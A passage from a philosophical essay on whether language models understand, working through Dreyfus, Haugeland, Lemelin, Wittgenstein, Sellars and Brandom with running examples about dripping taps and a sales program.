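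The dispute affects what a Heideggerian should say about the agent that repairs the sales program. On the pragmatist reading, its successful repairs count in its favour, while a text-only model has no comparable success with taps. If understanding is a grasp of possibilities, the agent still has some claim to understanding, because it can list several ways to correct the total and compare them. But section 31 is about possibilities that someone can live out, such as being a shopkeeper who keeps honest books. The agent could print the right total every month for years without having any such possibilities.

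Pragmatists have a better answer to the AlphaGo example than Hooke allows. Okrent's test applies only to purposeful activity, and he places the purposes of language in a community. A pragmatist can therefore accept that AlphaGo wins at Go and still ask whether winning is AlphaGo's purpose or only its builders'.

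## Dreyfus and Haugeland on what machines lack

Hubert Dreyfus, one of the pragmatist readers of Heidegger whom Hooke criticises, spent much of his career arguing that AI researchers had misunderstood human intelligence. He published *What Computers Can't Do* in 1972 and an expanded version twenty years later. In 1979 his former student John Haugeland wrote that "the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers don't give a damn."

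Both philosophers criticised programs whose facts and rules people had written by hand, an approach Haugeland later named "Good Old-Fashioned Artificial Intelligence". Language models learn from examples instead, and *What Hegel Has to Teach Us About AI* (Blog of the APA, 2023) remarks that books like Dreyfus's can look like relics from before deep learning. Some of his arguments do apply only to hand-written rules, but others concern needs and commitments, which training on text doesn't obviously supply.

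### Four assumptions

In *What Computers Still Can't Do*, Dreyfus (1992) attributes four assumptions to early AI researchers. Some hold up better than others when a network learns from data.

| Assumption | What it claims | How it bears on a trained network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Biological | The brain works like a digital computer, with neurons as on-off switches | Developers don't need it, and the units in a network take graded values |
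| Psychological | The mind works by applying rules to pieces of information | Developers don't need it, because nobody writes rules about taps or sales totals |
| Epistemological | Formal rules can reproduce all intelligent behaviour, whether or not people follow such rules | It survives in a weak form, because a network is itself a formula, though one with billions of numbers |
| Ontological | The world consists of separate facts that make sense without any context | A model doesn't rely on it much, because its numbers for a word depend on the words before it |

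The epistemological assumption is the hardest to judge. Dreyfus pointed out that astronomers can calculate the orbits of planets, although planets don't solve equations. He accepted that a computer might in principle simulate the physics of a brain in the same way. But he denied that anyone could state rules for intelligent behaviour in terms of facts and reasons, such as "if the tap drips, suspect the washer". A language model's arithmetic neither simulates a brain nor consists of such rules. Its success therefore doesn't refute his denial, but it does undermine much of the pessimism about computers that he drew from it.

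Dreyfus proposed a positive view to replace the assumptions. Components' *Building Heideggerian AI* quotes his example of giving presents. He argued that knowing what a gift is can't be stored as a fact separate from the skill of giving one, which includes choosing the right thing at the right moment.

### The problem of relevance

Even if programmers managed to write down everything people know, the program would still have to work out which facts matter in a given situation. Dreyfus's example was betting on a horse. A gambler usually considers the horse's age, its past races, the jockey and the competition. But on a particular day the deciding fact might be that the horse is allergic to goldenrod, or that the jockey has just quarrelled with the owner. No list of relevant facts drawn up beforehand would include everything that could matter.

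It isn't practical for a program to check everything. If it stores a million facts and any two of them might bear on each other, it has about 500 billion pairs to consider. Programmers can add rules about which facts are relevant in which situations, but to apply those rules the program has to recognise the situation, which requires knowing which facts about the situation are relevant. This regress has the same structure as Ryle's. The frame problem is a related difficulty about change. When a plumber shuts off the water, the washing machine stops filling but the kitchen stays the same colour. A program with a list of facts needs some way to update the fact about the washing machine without examining the one about the kitchen's colour.

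Language models avoid much of this problem. Training has adjusted their attention mechanism on a vast number of passages in which people mentioned what was relevant, so they don't search a list of facts. A current model that read about a sneezing horse and a field of goldenrod beside the track would very likely connect them. The hand-written approach never managed this. *Haugeland’s understanding* (Lemelin, 2025) mentions CYC, a long-running project to encode common sense by hand, whose comic blunders made it critics' favourite example of the approach.

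Dreyfus was right about hand-written common sense, but his problem of relevance is no longer a good reason to expect language models to fail at ordinary conversation. The user now has to judge some of what is relevant, though. A plumber at the sink may notice that the cupboard floor is damp and realise that the tap isn't the only leak. A text-only model learns of the damp floor only if the householder thinks it worth mentioning or the model asks.

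### From novice to expert

In *Mind over Machine* (1986), Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an engineering professor, described how adults acquire a skill. They distinguished five stages, and driving illustrates them well:

1. A novice follows rules that she can apply without experience, such as changing gear at a certain speed.
2. An advanced beginner also uses cues that people learn only from examples, such as the sound of a straining engine.
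3. A competent driver has more cues than she can attend to, so she chooses a goal and attends to whatever bears on it. She feels responsible for how her choice turns out.
4. A proficient driver sees at once that she is taking a wet bend too fast, but still has to decide what to do about it.
5. An expert takes her foot off the accelerator without deciding anything.

This was an attack on an idea that the University of Houston's *Dreyfus Class Presentation 1/26/98* (1998) traces to Socrates. He thought that anyone who understands piety must know the rules that separate pious from impious acts. Nobody he questioned could state them, and Plato concluded that people know such rules without being aware of it. In the 1980s, engineers who built "expert systems" interviewed doctors and geologists, hoping to extract such rules. The Dreyfus brothers thought that an expert pressed for her rules will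 only repeat the ones she learned as a beginner.

As evidence, they had the chess master Julio Kaplan play at five seconds a move while adding up numbers that he heard at about one per second. He more than held his own against a slightly weaker master. This suggests that fast expert play doesn't need conscious calculation. But the experiment can't rule out Plato's suggestion that experts follow rules unconsciously, and it tested only one player at one kind of chess.

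A language model doesn't fit neatly anywhere on this scale. Like experts, it learns from cases rather than stated rules. But much of its training text about taps is advice that experts wrote for novices, which hardly conveys a plumber's feel for a seized nut. An agent trained on whether its program repairs worked has had something more like practice.

The brothers' account seems least applicable to machines at its third stage. They held that learners who stay detached, and never feel bad about a poor choice, won't get past competence. AlphaGo got far past it by adjusting its weights after millions of games, and there is no reason to think that losing ever bothered it. Emotional involvement may well be how people become experts, but expert performance at Go evidently doesn't require it.

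### What Dreyfus thought of neural networks

Hubert Dreyfus welcomed research on neural networks. *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*, which he wrote with his brother, describes two opposed visions of what computers could be, dating from the 1950s: as systems that manipulate symbols representing the world, or as systems that model the brain and learn. The brothers thought that researchers had given up on the second far too early. Elsewhere, in a remark quoted in Components, Hubert Dreyfus said that networks seem to undermine the assumption that one needs a "theory of a domain" to behave intelligently in it.

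Components goes further and claims that working AI systems have falsified rationalism, the view that intelligence consists in reasoning from an accurate inner representation of the world. This conclusion is premature. A network that learns to recognise strawberries from many pictures shows that no programmer has to write down a theory of strawberries, but the network might still have formed one during training, much as the Othello model that Coelho Mollo and Millière cite learned to track the board.

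Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus worried that neural networks might generalise wrongly, because any set of examples fits many different patterns. They liked to tell a story, probably a legend, about an army network that learned to pick out photographs of tanks hidden among trees but failed on new photographs. The weather had been different on the day the tanks were photographed, and the network had learned to recognise the weather. They concluded that a network might need much of the human brain's structure to generalise as people do. To learn human-like associations from its own experience, it would also have to have human needs and emotions and a body that could be harmed.

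They made an exception for a network whose trainers specify the right associations. A language model is close to being that exception on an enormous scale, since its training text consists of connections people have already made, such as those between washers and leaks, or leaks and landlords. The argument therefore gives reason to expect a model without a body to have trouble with things people rarely write about, but not to do badly on well-documented subjects.

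### Why Heideggerian AI failed

By the 1990s some researchers had taken Dreyfus's criticisms seriously and tried to build machines based on Heidegger's philosophy. In *Why Heideggerian AI Failed and How Fixing It Would Require Making It More Heideggerian* (2007), Dreyfus argued that they hadn't followed Heidegger closely enough.

Rodney Brooks built robots that had no inner model of their surroundings and reacted directly to what they sensed. Dreyfus objected that they responded only to fixed features and didn't learn what else might be significant. Philip Agre and David Chapman wrote Pengi, a program that played a video game in which a penguin kicks blocks of ice at bees. Pengi represented things by their role in the game, such as the bee that was chasing the penguin, an approach close to Heidegger's account of equipment. But Agre and Chapman had decided in advance what the roles were and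 how to respond to each.

Dreyfus was more hopeful about the work of the neuroscientist Walter Freeman, who studied the sense of smell in rabbits. In Freeman's model, when a hungry rabbit finds a carrot, certain connections in its brain grow stronger. Later sniffs set off a pattern of activity that reflects what the smell means to the rabbit, not only its chemistry. When the rabbit learns a new smell, the patterns for the old ones shift too. The rabbit's needs have already shaped how it takes in the smell, so its brain doesn't have to look up whether carrots are relevant.

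Dreyfus argued that a machine built this way would respond to what matters to people only if it had a body very like ours, with our desires, pains and cultural background. He thought there was no chance of building computers that contained detailed models of human bodies and brains.

Dreyfus didn't consider a machine that could learn what matters to people from their writing. A text-only model that advises a tenant to ring the landlord at midnight about a burst pipe, but not about a slow drip, is responding sensibly to human concerns without sharing them. The part of his 2007 argument that still applies to such a model is that these concerns are not its own. Freeman's rabbit finds carrots significant because it gets hungry, and nothing comparable explains why the model distinguishes a drip from a burst pipe.

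### Haugeland's four holisms

Haugeland's essay *Understanding Natural Language* (1979) examines the same gap through reading. He thought language was a good test of a machine's intelligence because the test is so clear. According to Lancaster University's *The Prospects for AI*, the test is whether a machine can answer the same questions from a text that competent people could. Haugeland argued that answering them depends on four kinds of holism, or ways in which the sense of a part depends on a larger whole.

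The holism of intentional interpretation is the least demanding. Suppose someone claims that a strange device plays chess. She has to say what counts as its inputs and outputs, provide a reliable way to translate its outputs into moves, and let a sceptic play against it. The sceptic can read one output as a queen move only if other outputs were, say, particular knight and bishop moves. Each reading depends on all the others and on the rules of chess.

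Common-sense holism concerns what everyone knows. Haugeland's example is "I left my raincoat in the bathtub, because it was still wet." Grammar allows "it" to refer to the bathtub, but readers know it's the raincoat because they know people leave wet coats to drip where the water will do no harm. Haugeland calls this "real-time holism" because any piece of common knowledge might turn out to matter for the next sentence, whereas the rules of chess are fixed before the game starts.

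In situation holism, the reader needs a grasp of the particular circumstances as well as general knowledge. Haugeland tells a story about Khoja, who looks down a well one evening, sees the moon in it and tries to pull it out with a hook on a rope. The hook catches on a rock, and he pulls until it suddenly comes free and he falls on his back. He then sees the moon in the sky and feels proud of his work. Readers are never told that Khoja thinks he pulled the moon out of the well. They work this out by keeping track of what he believes and is trying to do.

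Haugeland's existential holism is the claim that understanding a text depends on what kind of being is reading it. He gave the example of a friend whose tame rat followed her around campus. A dog frightened the rat, and it ran so far up the leg of her jeans that any movement might have crushed it. "Very sheepishly", she let down her jeans and took it out, and passers-by applauded. The story is funny because she was embarrassed, and he thought that only a being with a sense of itself that events can awkwardly compromise knows what embarrassment is. A translator would also have to understand her embarrassment to choose among the German words for "sheepish", some of which are closer to "stupid" and others to "bashful". Haugeland concluded that only a being that cares about who it is can read at all.

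### Care that can't be bolted on

Haugeland said little about what giving a damn involves. Lemelin's article in Continental Philosophy Review gives a fuller account, drawing on Heidegger and on Haugeland's later work. Its central claim is that care and the capacity to take responsibility together make understanding possible.

Care is Heidegger's term for the structure of human existence, and Lemelin explains it in terms of time. People inherit a world they didn't choose, get absorbed in present routines and norms, and see themselves in terms of what they might become. He matches the first three holisms to the past, present and future. Common sense comes from the past, the rules of chess hold steady in the present, and a reader of a mystery novel looks ahead to possible solutions. A reader can combine all three at once because her own life has this structure, so existential holism unites the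 other three.

Responsibility is part of this account because caring about something includes caring whether one has got it right. Lemelin's example is a biologist who studies cell division. She has to heed both what she observes and what her discipline counts as possible, and question a result that doesn't replicate. In the extreme case, she might have to admit that the framework of her field has failed, even though her sense of who she is depends on it. Haugeland's model for this was the scientist who starts a revolution by abandoning a theory that no longer works. Lemelin says that understanding requires the capacity to do this, though not actually doing it. He says that language models don't understand because they lack a world that could fail in this way.

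Lemelin defends a transformative view of understanding against an additive one, adapting a distinction that the philosopher Matthew Boyle drew between theories of rationality. On the additive view, developers could reach understanding step by step, by scaling up a network, connecting a camera, passing more benchmarks and finally adding a sense of self. Boyle holds that reason changes what perceiving is, rather than adding a layer to the perception that people share with animals. Similarly, Lemelin holds that care changes what it is to follow a story or resolve an ambiguous word. A model and a person may therefore produce the same reading of the raincoat sentence by exercising different abilities.

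The usual objection is that birds and aeroplanes both fly, though they do it very differently. He replies that in the case of understanding, the supposed equivalents aren't equivalent. This states the transformative view without giving much reason to accept it, and he refers readers to Haugeland's later essays for the defence.

The analogy with Boyle also doesn't support the claim Lemelin needs, that nothing without care understands at all. Boyle says that people and animals perceive in different ways, not that animals fail to perceive. By the same reasoning, care might make human understanding different in kind from whatever a model has, and the model might still understand in its own way.

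### Models and the first three holisms

Lemelin concedes that current models appear to meet all the conditions in the first three holisms. ChatGPT's answer to him was that the raincoat was wet, because a wet bathtub would be no reason to leave a coat there. He also reports that language models have beaten the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of problems with ambiguous pronouns that researchers used as a leading test of common sense. Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, long-standing sceptics about machine common sense, accept this, but Jacob Browning and Yann LeCun question whether the challenge tested common sense.

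The raincoat sentence has been in print since 1979, so a model may have been trained on it, along with an explanation. A new sentence is a better test. In "She left the valve in the vinegar because it was still furred up", "it" refers to the valve, not the vinegar, and current models generally interpret sentences like this correctly.

None of this refutes the first three holisms. Haugeland claimed that the sense of a sentence depends on a larger whole, not that no machine could ever take that whole into account. Language models succeed partly because they take much of it into account, as a holist would have recommended. Their success counts against the hope of building understanding from a dictionary and a grammar, and against the expectation that common sense would always be a barrier for machines.

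### Whether anything could test the fourth

In 1979 Haugeland tied even existential holism to performance. He thought a system with no sense of embarrassment could not choose the right German word for "sheepish". A current chatbot readily offers "verlegen", which means embarrassed, and can explain why the crowd applauded. Existential holism has done badly as a prediction of what machines without a self could do, unless chatbots have come to care about who they are, which few Haugelandians would accept.

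Lemelin's version avoids this result by giving up the prediction. If abilities that work equally well can still be different abilities, then no translation, however good, counts in a model's favour. Like Searle's argument, the fourth holism might then be true, but a model's answers can't show that it is false.

Lemelin appeals to behaviour at one point, when he says that models' indifference to the stakes of language can have gruesome consequences. He cites a lawsuit by a mother who alleges that a chatbot led her son to kill himself. But people who care about things sometimes do terrible harm with words too. And if harmful answers are evidence of indifference, careful answers to someone in distress should be some evidence against it.

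A Haugelandian could look for behavioural evidence of responsibility, for example by checking whether a system gives up an approach it has relied on when the approach stops working, even if nobody tells it to. Haugeland left room for change, writing only that machines "at present" lack any personality. An essay in Epoché Magazine (2023) draws on him and Heidegger to argue that, with enough time, "we might make computers give a damn". Lemelin also allows that an artificial system might understand if it could take responsibility, but his view rules out achieving this by adding a component to an otherwise unchanged system.

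### Caring about a task and grasping it

One could reply that caring explains why people act, while understanding concerns what they grasp. A plumber may not care whether a tap drips but still know why it does. The lazy programmer who typed in March's total may also understand the sales program well.

A Haugelandian would answer that these people are indifferent only to one job. The programmer has neglected a responsibility, and only someone who can have responsibilities can neglect one. Grasping something also already involves a kind of care. Taking a rubber ring as a washer means holding that washers can do some things and not others. If a new washer leaks, the plumber has to decide whether she fitted it badly or was wrong about the tap. Someone for whom nothing could count as a mistake wouldn't be taking the ring as a washer, or as anything else.

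This answer is better than it first appears, because it connects care with what a person grasps and not only with her motives. But an agent that repairs the sales program also responds to mistakes. If the total is still a day short after its first edit, it looks for another cause. The Haugelandian must say that this isn't enough, because the agent meets a standard that matters to the shopkeeper without holding itself to that standard. The two sides disagree about whether understanding requires holding oneself to a standard. Small children make this requirement doubtful, since a two-year-old can understand that the tap is dripping long before she cares about who she is as an "enduring whole", in Haugeland's phrase.

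His requirement is more plausible for some of the stories he chose. In one of Aesop's fables, a snake kills a farmer's son, and the farmer cuts off the snake's tail. When the farmer later brings sweetmeats and proposes renewing their friendship, the snake refuses, saying that the farmer will never forget the loss of his son, and the snake will never forget the loss of its tail. A model can explain the refusal, perhaps better than most people can. But a reader who has never had anything to lose might still be missing something about why the sweetmeats were no use, though that reader need not be missing anything about a washer.

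## Meaning as use in Wittgenstein, Sellars and Brandom

A plumber who holds herself to a standard learned it from other people, who showed her what counts as a sound repair and corrected her when she got it wrong. In the *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein argued that words also get their meaning from practices in which people teach and correct one another. Some philosophers conclude from his arguments that language models understand a good deal, and others that they understand nothing.

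### Use and going on

Wittgenstein wanted to free his readers from the idea that every word names something. He imagines a builder who calls out "Slab!" and an assistant who brings him one. The assistant understands the call if he responds to it correctly, whether or not he pictures a slab. Wittgenstein calls such an activity, together with its words, a language-game. He writes in section 43 that, for a large class of cases, "the meaning of a word is its use in the language". When a tenant tells her landlord that the tap is dripping, she is probably asking him to do something about it, and he would miss this if he knew only which object "tap" stands for.

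Wittgenstein treats understanding similarly. In section 151, a pupil watches someone write 1, 5, 11, 19, 29 and suddenly says that he can go on. A formula may have occurred to him, or he may have noticed that the gaps are 4, 6, 8 and 10. Wittgenstein denies that either experience is the understanding, because the same formula could occur to someone who did not know how to use it. We say that the pupil understands because, after his training, he can carry on with 41.

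But what makes 41 the right way to carry on? In section 185, a teacher trains a pupil to add 2. The pupil does this correctly up to 1000, but then writes 1004, 1008, 1012 and insists that he is going on in the same way. His earlier answers fit the teacher's rule, but they also fit a rule of adding 2 up to 1000 and 4 after that. The teacher could explain the rule with another rule, but the pupil might misread that too. In a 1982 book on these passages, Saul Kripke concluded that no fact about the pupil alone, not even one about his brain, determines which rule he is following. Many scholars doubt that Wittgenstein meant this.

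Wittgenstein responds that people mostly follow rules without interpreting them first. Training brings them to react alike, and at some point they run out of reasons and simply do what they do. He calls the shared activities and reactions behind this agreement a form of life. On this view, the pupil's 1004 is a mistake because adding 2 is a practice he shares with other people, and in that practice 1002 comes after 1000.

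The Dreyfus brothers raised much the same puzzle about neural networks with their tank story. If Kripke is right, examining a model's weights couldn't show which rule it follows, any more than examining a person's brain could show which rule they follow.

### Competence or a place in the practice

In a passage from a 2022 paper, quoted in *Large Language Models and the Philosophy of Language Games*, the philosopher Reto Gubelmann treats understanding language as a competence, which a being shows by adapting on its own to a wide variety of linguistic tasks in many settings. He thought that the models of the time were, in some sense, close to meeting this standard. Current models are closer, and can explain why a tap drips, draft a complaint to the landlord and then turn the complaint into a limerick. Someone who objects that no inner understanding accompanies a model's words seems to be looking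 for the sort of inner accompaniment that Wittgenstein told his readers not to look for.

Fenoglio (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion in *Asymmetric Communication*. He describes a conversation with a language model as a new type of language-game in which only the human judges whether an output is correct. Only humans answer for the consequences, and an output has no standing in the conversation until a human takes it up. If a model wrongly advises a householder to fit a 12-millimetre washer, the householder has to find the mistake and deal with the leak.

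Fenoglio bases this on Wittgenstein's rule-following passages. A machine can print the same numbers as someone adding 2, but to follow the rule it must belong to a practice in which others can correct it and ask it to justify itself. He therefore thinks more capable models won't change anything. No behaviour could show that a system belongs to the practice, because belonging is a position participants hold, not something a test could detect.

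His third condition does little to separate models from people. A plumber's written report has no effect on anyone either if nobody opens it. But the plumber, unlike a model, has to answer for the report if somebody opens it next year and it is wrong. The argument therefore depends mainly on accountability, which depends partly on social arrangements. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could make artificial systems accountable in this way. Children also become accountable gradually, as adults start to hold them to what they say.

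He also cites Wittgenstein's remark that if a lion could talk, we couldn't understand it, because we don't share its form of life. Chatbots are an awkward case for this remark. They share less of our life than lions do, since they neither eat nor sleep, yet people easily understand their output. Fenoglio can answer that people interpret the output within their own practices. That is surely part of the explanation, but it leaves open why the output fits those practices so well.

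We can't decide between the two readings from the text of the *Investigations*. In section 360, Wittgenstein says that we apply the word "think" only to human beings and what is like them. Gubelmann and Fenoglio disagree about which similarities matter.

### What a model has instead of context

Christoph Durt, who helped develop the comparison of language to a glove, offers an explanation of that fit in *The Meaning of Context and Co-text for Human Understanding*, which distinguishes two things that people call context. Co-text is the text around a word. Context in the full sense also includes the situation, the speaker's purpose, the culture and whatever else affects how people understand the word. Suppose a plumber on the phone tells a householder to "turn it off first". Standing in a wet kitchen, she knows at once that "it" is the water supply. A model can usually work this out from the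 neighbouring words.

Wittgenstein's "use" includes the whole context in which a word is used, whereas distributional semantics, a theory from linguistics, considers only co-text, the words around it. Its slogan, from the linguist J. R. Firth, is "You shall know a word by the company it keeps". The computer scientist Christopher Manning defends a similar view with the example of the shehnai. He thinks that someone who has never seen or heard one, but learns that it is like a traditional Indian oboe, has grasped part of the word's meaning, and that models grasp meanings in the same way. Durt replies that this person learns something from the definition only because she already understands "Indian" and "oboe". Harnad made the same point about dictionaries. Durt adds that a baby who knows no words already finds people and things meaningful.

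Durt also claims that sensors wouldn't help, because a camera would only give the model more data that relates to other data. But nerves also deliver signals that relate to other signals, so something else must explain why a baby has a context and a robot doesn't. If the explanation is that the baby is alive and needs things, his argument depends on the enactive view.

More usefully, he proposes that we ask how far co-text can make up for missing context, instead of whether models understand context. He thinks it can go remarkably far, because people produced the patterns in the text while using words in real situations.

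### Counting the company words keep

Numbers can record how words are used. For example, someone could count how often each of three words occurs near "water", "drip" and "verse" in a short collection of texts.

| Word | Near "water" | Near "drip" | Near "verse" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| tap | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| valve | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| poem | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Each row is a vector. Cosine similarity measures how nearly two vectors point in the same direction. To calculate it, multiply the matching entries, add up the results, and divide by the product of the vectors' lengths. For "tap" and "valve":

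(4 × 3 + 3 × 2 + 0 × 0) ÷ (√(4² + 3²) × √(3² + 2²)) = 18 ÷ (5 × 3.606) ≈ 0.998

For "tap" and "poem", the top line is 4 × 0 + 3 × 0 + 0 × 5, so the similarity is 0. Counts are never negative, so similarity here ranges from 0, when two words appear with none of the same words, to 1, when they appear with the same words in the same proportions. Language models learn their vectors by predicting text rather than by counting, but Gubelmann regards word vectors in general as powerful ways to "register the use of words".

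The table partly fits semantic holism, the view that a word has its meaning only through its place in the language as a whole. The row for "tap" records only how the word relates to other words, not what a tap is. But a thorough holist thinks a change anywhere in the language could affect the meaning of "tap", whereas new counts for "poem" would not change the row for "tap". A trained network is more holistic because all its words share the same weights, so further training on poetry could slightly change how it processes "tap".

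Holists usually care about which claims follow from which, and counts of which words occur together don't capture this directly. "Open" and "closed" occur near many of the same words, so their vectors will be similar, although a tap that is fully open can't also be closed. Since language models rarely confuse the two, they must have learned more about the words than a table of such counts contains.

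The philosopher M. Beatrice Fazi takes the holistic picture further, arguing that a language model builds a self-contained world out of the relations among its representations. Denson objects in *On the Very Idea of a (Synthetic) Conceptual Scheme* that such a separate world makes little sense, and that a model's words are about the same world as everyone else's.

### Whether any two speakers mean the same

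Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore raised a well-known objection to holism in *Holism: A Shopper's Guide* (1992). If the meaning of "tap" depends on everything a speaker would infer about taps, then two speakers who differ on any of those inferences mean different things by the word. A plumber and her customer couldn't even disagree about whether all taps have washers, because they would be talking about different things. The customer would also change what she meant by "tap" every time she learned something about taps.

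Holists usually reply that people can communicate as long as their meanings are similar. Fodor and Lepore answered that judging how similar two meanings are requires a shared standard of comparison. Two rows of the table are easy to compare because they have the same columns, but two speakers may have no such standard in common.

Comparing patterns of similarity partly answers this point. Suppose we count how often words occur near "sink", "plumber" and "rhyme" in a second collection of texts, and get (2, 4, 0) for "tap", (1, 3, 0) for "valve" and (0, 0, 6) for "poem". The columns are all different from the earlier ones, but the overall pattern is almost the same. The similarity of "tap" and "valve" is 14 ÷ (√20 × √10), or about 0.990, and the similarity of each to "poem" is still 0. The researchers whose bilingual dictionaries Søgaard cites relied on the same idea.

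Three words are too few for this to work on its own, because "sonnet", "ode" and "spanner" also include two close words and one distant one. With many thousands of words, a wrong match is much harder to find. Holists still need to say how similar two meanings must be for people to be talking about the same thing, but a rough standard is enough for everyday conversation.

Fodor and Lepore's other objection concerns how meanings combine. People can understand "brown cow" if they understand "brown" and "cow". But if people infer that brown cows are dangerous, and that inference is part of the meaning of "brown cow", then that part of the meaning comes from neither word. Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, reply that the objection assumes a clean division between truths of meaning and truths of fact, which the philosopher W. V. Quine had already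 questioned. They add that a language model learns that bachelors are unmarried and that brown cows are dangerous by the same process. The appeal to Quine is the better part of the reply, since a model might learn two kinds of truth in the same way even if they were different. The reply also leaves unexplained how people understand combinations they have never heard, such as "a homesick tap".

### Three kinds of move

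The American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars used the idea of a language-game to describe how language connects with the rest of life. In a 1954 paper, he distinguished moves within language from transitions into and out of it. For example, a householder who sees water falling from the spout and says that the tap is dripping makes a transition from perception into language. When she concludes that the washer is probably worn, she makes a move within language. When she says that she will shut off the water and then reaches for the stopcock, she makes a transition from language into action.

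A text-only model makes moves only within language. A model that takes photographs as input may also make transitions from perception into language. Whether an agent's commands are transitions from language into action is also disputed, and the answer depends on what counts as acting.

The philosopher J. C. Nyíri thought that Sellars's approach, like Wittgenstein's, makes the distinction between syntactic and semantic rules look unnatural. Searle's Chinese room argument relies on that distinction, and Nyíri thought the argument fails partly for this reason. But the man in the room makes no transitions of his own between Chinese and perception or action, so a follower of Sellars can still say that he lacks most of what a Chinese speaker has.

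### Commitments, entitlements and a score

Robert Brandom built on Sellars and Wittgenstein in *Making It Explicit* (1994). His theory is a form of inferentialism, the view that the meaning of a sentence lies in what follows from it, what supports it and what it rules out. Most of the inferences he means are material ones, which depend on the content of the words and not on logical form. "It's an apple, so it's a fruit" is a good inference without a hidden premise that all apples are fruit. Topos Institute's *Taking nonlogical concepts seriously* (2024) puts the general idea another way: if some premises are a good reason for a conclusion, it is incoherent to accept them all and reject the conclusion.

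According to Brandom, a parrot that learns to squawk "red" at red things isn't claiming that anything is red, because its squawk isn't part of a practice with norms. *A Brandom-ian view of Reinforcement Learning towards strong-AI* (2018) describes his three levels: systems that only respond reliably, rational beings that play the game of giving and asking for reasons, and logical beings that also have words for talking about their own inferences.

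In that game, someone who asserts something commits herself to it and to what follows from it. She is entitled to that commitment if she can defend it when challenged. Participants keep track of each other's commitments and entitlements, which Brandom calls scorekeeping. The table shows how a householder might keep score while a plumber advises her over the phone.

| What happens | The plumber's commitments | His entitlement |
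| --- | --- | --- |
| He says the washer is worn. | The washer is worn, so the tap has a washer. | She grants it for now, because he is a plumber. |
| She asks how he knows, and he says it drips even when fully closed. | The same, plus that it drips when closed. | He has given a reason, which she accepts. |
| She reads out the label, which says that the tap has ceramic discs and no washer. | The same, but they now clash with what she has told him. | He loses it for the washer, unless he can show that the label is wrong. |
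| He takes back the washer and says that a disc is probably cracked. | It drips when closed, and a disc is probably cracked. | The drip and the label support the new claim. |

The drip was a good reason to suspect the washer until the householder reported what the label said. New information often undermines material inferences in this way, and a good scorekeeper notices when it does. Each participant also keeps a separate score. If the plumber suspects that the householder has misread the label, he won't accept her claim about the ceramic discs himself, but he will still treat her as committed to it.

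### The case that models can play

The inferentialist case for models starts from the fact that a language model could produce every sentence of the plumber's part. Arai and Tsugawa argue that models acquire material inferences from the text in which people make them. Since Brandom explains meaning through public norms rather than states of mind, they think we can apply his theory to models without first settling whether models have intentions. Ryan Simonelli's *Sapience without sentience* (2026) also takes an inferentialist approach to language models. Sambrotta (2026), in *Commentary on “LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons”*, cites it as a defence of the idea that sapience, the capacity for conceptual understanding, can exist without sentience, the kind of awareness that animals have.

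Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, make a related argument that leaves out social norms. They hold that a concept gets its meaning from its relations to other internal states, and that models probably capture important aspects of meaning in this way. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless*, reject this defence, arguing that outputs have literal meanings only if there are the right kind of intentions behind them, and that language models can't plausibly have such intentions.

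Arai and Tsugawa's argument has a gap concerning text-only models. Brandom defends strong inferentialism, which counts perception among the circumstances that make a claim appropriate. Arai and Tsugawa concede that a text-only model may fit only hyper-inferentialism, which leaves perception out, and that models with images might fit the strong version. They don't regard this as a problem for their analysis. But if Brandom is right, someone who could never tell by looking whether a tap was dripping, and didn't rely on anyone who could, would lack part of the concept of dripping.

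They also propose that truth for language models is a matter of consensus, and that training on human ratings helps provide the norms. But raters can be wrong, which is also a problem for Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument. If all the raters wrongly believed that every tap has a washer, that claim would count as true for the model.

### Following a pattern and answering to a norm

Sambrotta argues that models conform to patterns of inference without being subject to norms. He relies on Brandom's rejection of two opposite accounts of rules. Regulism holds that following a rule means consulting an explicit statement of it, which leads to the regress that Wittgenstein described. Regularism holds that following a rule just means behaving regularly. But the pupil who wrote 1004 was also behaving regularly, and if his rule is whatever pattern he produces, he can never break it. Sambrotta thinks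 that models have only this kind of regularity.

Sambrotta argues that training on human ratings doesn't supply the missing correction, because correcting a speaker means treating her as committed to what she said and responsible for it. The distinction is reasonable, since a parent who says "No, that's the shower" is correcting a child's mistake, while a rater who prefers one answer about taps to another isn't accusing anybody of a mistake.

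His other argument, that training gives models only statistical norms about which words follow which, is weaker. By his own account, meaning depends on a speaker's standing among others, not on an inner state, so it shouldn't matter whether the speaker acquired her habits from statistics. Children may also learn a good deal of language from how often words occur together, and nobody denies them standing as speakers for that reason.

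Sambrotta prefers to call a chatbot's outputs "degenerate speech acts", which have the form of assertions although nobody takes on the commitments. In the phone call about the tap, the householder would be keeping score of commitments that nobody had made. Sambrotta rejects the suggestion that a chatbot asserts things on someone else's behalf, because there is usually no identifiable person who stands behind the content. He also rejects the comparison with a young child whose assertions are only partly formed.

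Withdrawals are a good source of evidence. Muhammad (2026), in *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, took a short answer from Claude Sonnet, an Anthropic model, on whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends, and treated it as a set of commitments. One probe introduced morally loaded vocabulary, and another stipulated a research finding that conflicted with one of the answer's optimistic premises. The model stayed coherent and could discuss revising its view, but Muhammad found that it "does not cleanly own withdrawals". One answer from one model is weak evidence, and people are often bad at withdrawing claims too.

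If a plumber takes back his claim on Monday, his customer can hold him to that on Tuesday, but a chatbot that has retracted the same claim may repeat it in a new conversation unless its developer has given it a record of the old one. Such a record would let users hold the chatbot to what it said earlier. Sambrotta would presumably answer that keeping a record of commitments isn't the same as having commitments.

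### Irenic pragmatism

In *Do LLMs Speak?*, Leighton suggests an "irenic", or peace-seeking, pragmatism that makes progress without first choosing a theory of meaning. It starts from what the rival theories already accept about language models, which is that people act on the outputs and draw inferences from them, and that the outputs change when people object. A theorist who wants to add a requirement, such as intentions or causal links to the world, must show that it helps with the purpose at hand and doesn't just exclude models by definition.

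Theories of meaning that require speakers to have particular intentions often exclude too much. On a demanding theory, a speaker means something only if she intends her audience to recognise her intention. Leighton points out that a two-year-old who says "want" and points at a cookie communicates without such complicated intentions. A passer-by can also rely on a scribbled note that reads "It's raining", even if its writer was only doodling.

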